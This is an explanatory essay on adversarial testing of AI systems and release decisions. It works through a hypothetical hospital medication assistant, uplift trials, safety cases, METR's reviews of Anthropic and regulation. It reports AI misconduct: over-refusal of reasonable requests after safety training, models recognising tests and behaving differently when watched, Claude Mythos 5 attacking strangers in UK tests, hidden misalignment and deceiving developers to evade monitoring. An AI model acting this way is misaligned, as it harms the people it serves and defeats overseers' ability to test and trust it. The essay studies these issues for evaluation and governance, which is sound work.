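Even a correct forbidden answer may not help anyone do harm. The person may already have been able to find it online, or may lack the skill to use it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should measure the difference an AI makes to what people can do. They propose comparing three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is the uplift ratio,

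$$U=\frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has created a new danger. The group in which the AI works alone shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on its answer.

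The ratio should be reported with the underlying rates. An AI that raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 people to 5 in 1,000 has a ratio of 5. One that raises it from 40% to 80% has a ratio of only 2, but it enables 100 times as many additional people to succeed.

Good answers don't always lead to practical success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far comparing novices with and without AI on complex biology in a real laboratory. AI helped them start tasks and get further through the procedures, but did not increase the share who finished in the time allowed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. Some laboratory skills, such as recognising healthy cells, are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading an explanation.

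The models in that trial are more than a year old, so the result is not good evidence about what a novice could do today. Human trials generally have this problem because they are slow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used computer-based tasks that needed no laboratory, but one group of participants still worked on them for two months. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores and running human trials as spot checks. Until someone has tested such predictions, a developer that finds a jailbreak that produces accurate answers should assume that it could help somebody.

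### Fewer errors or different ones

The best evidence that adversarial testing improves reliability comes from failures that people find, repair and then test in new settings. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write false medical advice that treated one drug as two, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match the names, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o still complied with all 50 requests. This is very similar to the hospital's problem with painkillers and cold remedies that share an ingredient.

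Chen and colleagues then trained two smaller models on 300 requests of this kind, paired with refusals. Before the training, GPT-4o mini rejected 12 of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data. Afterward it rejected all 100, and Llama 3 8B went from 30 to 99. Both models also made the same mistake less often with writers, singers and places, so they had learned more than a list of drug names. Their scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed.

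But the trained models also refused reasonable requests. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 out of 20, and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause over-refusal, which is hard to accept given these results. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a model can develop a new problem while its benchmark scores stay steady.

Training a model to resist pressure can have a similar side effect. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when users objected. On one set of factual claims, this made it 33 percentage points less likely to give in. It also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence. A pharmacist, for example, would then have more trouble correcting the assistant's mistakes.

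The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same training on another set of questions improved both behaviours. When Ma and colleagues trained four models both to resist empty objections and to accept evidence, both behaviours improved in nine of 16 combinations of model and question set. That is better than training on one behaviour alone, but far from dependable. Redwood's project is another reason for caution, because doubling the time needed to find a failure left its measured error rate on ordinary text unchanged.

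Adversarial testing is much better at finding unreliable answers than at making answers reliable. Training on its findings can help, but if the examples only reward doubting the question or refusing to change an answer, the model will probably do both too often. The hospital should extend the matched pairs in its over-refusal test to these cases, pairing each misleading question with a sound one and each mistaken patient with one who is right.

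None of those tests can show whether patients are getting better answers overall. To find out, a pharmacist needs to grade the assistant's answers to a random sample of real questions, both before and after the repair. If the repair cut the share of wrong answers from 4% to 3%, the hospital would need separate samples of about 5,300 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Giving both versions the same questions could reduce that number considerably, because the pharmacist could concentrate on the answers that changed.

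## Reporting the results and deciding on release

The hospital now has transcripts, a list of repairs and several sets of figures. Its medical director, who took no part in the testing, must decide whether patients may use the assistant, and will mostly rely on the testers' report.

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-teaming results, and the organisation had published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases they studied. They drew up a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test, including which version of the model they are attacking and who is responsible for repairs. These details matter because, as Kaur notes, changing the test can change the violation rate even if the model stays the same.

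### The hospital's report

A usable report can be short. The hospital's might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The repaired assistant with its filter on, as patients would use it |
| Bound | The written dose rule, applied to whole conversations |
| Threat model | A patient with an ordinary account, the chat window and fifty messages per drug |
| Not tested | Uploaded letters, staff who can edit the instructions, children's doses, languages other than English |
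| Testers | Two pharmacists and three outside red-teamers, who knew how the filter worked and spent 20 hours each; total cost $10,000 |
| Check on the testers | Four of the five broke a copy with a known fault |
| Written questions | Ten wordings for each of 52 drugs, one answer to each: no violations in 520 answers |
| Expert attacks | Five separate campaigns: no violations |
| Judge | A third pharmacist, who caught 48 of 50 known violations mixed in with the answers |
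| Over-refusal | The assistant refused 9 of 100 questions that it should have answered |
| Known failure left open | The model doesn't recognise some foreign brand names, so staff answer any message that names an unknown product |

The written questions and the expert attacks need separate rows because they have different trial units. Someone in a hurry might add them up and write that the assistant resisted 525 attacks, which would be meaningless. The report should then state what the hospital concludes:

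> We are 95% confident that fewer than about 1.1% of answers to questions like these break the dose rule. Five experts each spent 20 hours trying to make the system break the rule, and none succeeded. We make no claim about anything listed as not tested, or about whether a dose below the maximum is right for the patient.

The 1.1% limit is about twice what it would be for 520 unrelated questions, because the assistant tends to pass or fail all the wordings about one drug together.

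Testers should report the foreign brand names to the director even though staff now handle those messages, because the arrangement will fail if nobody is on duty at night. The hospital can leave the wording of successful attacks out of a public version if it discloses the omission and states who can read the full version.

### Rewriting a weak sentence

Before Claude Mythos 5 attacked strangers during the UK's tests, Anthropic had described its behaviour in the system card as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". A reader can't tell from that phrase which behaviour Anthropic compared, in what situations, or how large a difference it would have noticed. Anthropic could have supported a narrower claim, with figures from its own records in place of the letters:

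> In *n* runs of the scenarios listed below, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in *a* and Opus 4.8 in *b*, judged by the same written criterion. With 95% confidence, their rates in these scenarios differ by less than *d*. No scenario had both a task with no permitted solution and signs that some targets were real, so we make no claim about such cases.

The UK's later finding that Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Opus 4.8 would not have contradicted this version. The last sentence would also have pointed other testers to the gap. But Anthropic could have written that sentence only if somebody had already thought of the missing scenario, and perhaps nobody had. The list of scenarios therefore matters most, because an outsider who reads it may notice a scenario that the developer missed.

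Evaluators sometimes state limits this plainly. After running Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5". The model had solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find the limit.

### From test results to a safety case

A test report describes how a system behaved during testing. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, so it also needs premises about conditions outside the test.

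*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer. The developer's red team first estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts this estimate into a model of how many people attempting misuse would give up and how much harm the rest would do. It keeps updating the result after release and responds if the risk rises.

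A much simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Let $N$ be the number of people a year who try to misuse the model, $s(h)$ the share who would keep going for the $h$ hours that a jailbreak takes, and $u$ the share of those whom the answers enable to do something they otherwise couldn't. Then

$$\text{successful misuses per year}=N\times s(h)\times u.$$

Suppose 1,000 people try each year, 2% would persist for 30 hours, and 5% of those would succeed only because of the model's answers. The model then enables one successful misuse a year. If someone posts the jailbreak online, $h$ drops to a few minutes and perhaps 90% persist, which raises the total to 45 a year.

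Red teaming supplies only $h$. Trials that compare people with and without AI can help with $u$, but $N$ and $s$ have to come from police records, intelligence or guesswork. A tenfold error in $N$ changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in $u$, however carefully the red team worked. No test can establish whether one successful misuse a year is acceptable, which it might be for fraud but certainly isn't for a biological weapon.

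The argument also needs evidence that the company sells the same system it tested, that it would notice a jailbreak spreading, and that it could respond in time. Sending prompts to the model cannot establish these facts about the company, but inspectors can check them by reading logs and holding drills.

Kaur points out that more tests don't always strengthen the case for release, because all the tests that a model recognises as tests may measure the same test-time behaviour.

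The hospital's safety case would have the same gaps. The director has a limit of 1.1% on violations, but also needs to know how many patients would act on a wrong dose, whether a pharmacist would catch the mistake at the counter, and what patients do now. If most patients now guess, an assistant with a small error rate could be an improvement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains the most prominent real argument of this type. Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment existed. Behavioural tests are only part of the evidence. For the claim about severe misalignment that would show up everywhere, Anthropic also cites its experience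 with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and the way it trained the models in the report.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed an Anthropic report which concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

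METR found the argument from limited capability the most convincing part of the case, but it will be the first part to stop holding because it weakens as models become more capable. In June, METR's own tests had failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, although those tests covered software and research rather than sabotage.

METR has made similar criticisms before. In its 2025 review of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, METR thought some conclusions might be overconfident but still considered significant sabotage risk unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. In March, METR (2026) mainly disputed whether Anthropic's alignment tests for Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, since the model might have recognised them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's argument didn't adequately support its conclusion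 that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development with catastrophic results. Reviewing the August version of the report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could be right to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. But a company deciding on release should also want a sound argument, because it will reuse the argument for the next model.

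### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duty to test a model adversarially is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

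The Act has no pass mark. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply, and it comes closer to setting one. Each company that signs the code sets its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and promises to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine those that refuse.

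The US approach is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. The White House hasn't published the framework, as Hiscott and colleagues reported in August, so outsiders can't know what test result would lead to a block.

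State laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in US states and abroad, on requiring companies to adopt and publish such frameworks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, with government evaluators working inside companies and testing models even before internal use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent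 organisations for testing.

| Rule | Requires a test? | Requires a result? | Lets a government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, adversarial testing | No pass mark, but developers must reduce risks | Not in advance; the Commission can seek withdrawal |
| US framework (in use) | Voluntary early access | Unpublished | Not on paper, but the government used export controls in June 2026 |
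| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers must publish how they assess risk | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes, federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, by independent organisations | Yes, enough to win approval | Yes, every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, by independent organisations | No binding federal standard | Yes |

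A rule that only requires companies to test their systems is easy to satisfy badly. A company could hire ten unskilled testers for an afternoon, document that they found nothing, and claim to have done adversarial testing. A rule that requires a specific test result is harder to evade, but only if the regulator also sets the threat model and vets the testers, because almost any system will do well against weak attackers.

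The duties in this table apply to the developer of the underlying model, so the hospital couldn't rely on them to make its assistant safe. An assistant that recommends doses may count as a medical device, in which case the hospital or its supplier would also have to follow the rules for medical devices.

### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that public talk of red teaming reassures regulators more than it solves their problem. The 2023 US executive order on AI called for red teaming without specifying which risks it should catch, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. A company could meet such a vague demand and learn very little. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied, crowds with limited time mostly tried attacks that were likely to succeed easily, so harder risks may have gone untested.

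In *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues accept that red teaming can identify risks, but see substantial limits to how well it can address real harm or assess a system's overall safety. They want companies to combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. Even a perfect red team at the hospital would test only the rule it was given, so its attacks would not reveal whether patients object to the assistant replacing a telephone line to a pharmacist.

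Kaur replies that safety tests still have value despite their weaknesses, and compares them with drug trials. Regulators once took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. They then demanded trials large enough to support the claim, with the plan fixed in advance. AI developers could likewise publish the claim, the number of trials and the acceptable failure rate before testing starts.

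This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but not the objection from Friedler and colleagues, because even a well-designed trial can't settle whose interests count or who should bear the consequences of a mistake. The critics are right that red teaming can't substitute for accountability. But auditors and the public also need facts to argue about, and a competent attack is one of the few ways to get them before somebody is hurt.

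Testing to find failures can also conflict with testing to decide on release. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who warned in 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may make people share less about weaknesses. If the hospital's engineers know that every failure will count against release, they have a reason not to mention the part of the system that worries them. The hospital should therefore let one team search freely for failures with the engineers' help, and have different people run the final test.

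### Who the testers answer to

Outside evaluators usually depend on the company they are evaluating. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the October review of misalignment risk, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about the October review, but if a company vetoed a review under such terms, the public would not learn about it.

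Later terms let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. That reason may be legitimate, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuous access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The comparison does fail on the last point, since a bank can't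 dismiss its regulator. METR also can't stop a release, though it can embarrass Anthropic. The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to accept in full, because it has repeatedly published criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and carries no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The deadlines for control standards fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so the companies are due to hire auditors before they have agreed on the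 standards to audit against.

That order of events illustrates a worry that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring loss of control, and AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about it that an auditor could verify. Until that changes, auditors will mostly be giving opinions. These can still be valuable, but companies shouldn't present them as certificates.

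Supporters of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act hoped that competition among verifiers would help. In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom called for a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This accountability is essential because a developer that picks and pays its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis.

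A company's terms of service may forbid the attacks that uninvited testers need to make, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith. Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree not to take legal action against the outside evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring after release, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. It's unclear how far the policy covers someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing.

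The hospital can settle this in a one-page document. The hospital should give testers written permission, promise not to take action against anyone who follows the rules, and let them publish their findings after a fixed period, say 90 days, whether or not it has fixed the problem.

### Testing after release

A system can be released in stages. Across the national network, with 100,000 questions a day, the hospital's limit of 1.1% would allow about 1,100 violations daily, which is too many. At a single hospital with 200 questions a day, it would allow about two, and a pharmacist could read every answer before the patient sees it. The director could reasonably approve that. If the pharmacist found no violations in a month, or about 6,000 answers, the limit would fall to about 0.05% for that hospital's patients, assuming the answers were independent.

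Afterwards the pharmacist could read a random 200 answers a week. If the violation rate rose to 2%, each week's sample would have a 98% chance of containing at least one violation, but if the rate rose only to 0.2%, the chance would be 33%. So the hospital also needs ways to find rare failures, such as a button for patients to report bad answers, a search for answers with unusually high doses, and a request that local pharmacists call when a patient mentions strange advice.

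Some events should trigger a new test immediately, such as the supplier updating the model, a change in a drug's licensed maximum, or the hospital starting to accept uploaded letters, which its report lists as untested. A jailbreak posted online should too, because an attack may then take less effort than the safety case assumed. The fixed questions can be rerun automatically after each change, but a new threat model needs new attackers.

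Developers of frontier models also have legal duties to report incidents, but what they must report depends on how the law defines an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with the laws of California and New York. The state laws count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring as critical safety incidents, but the federal draft did not. A developer that reported only what the draft listed could therefore have omitted the kind of failure that tests before release are worst at finding.

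Before any patient uses the assistant, the director should write down what would make the hospital switch it off and who can do so at any hour. One confirmed violation that reached a patient would be a sensible reason to pause it.
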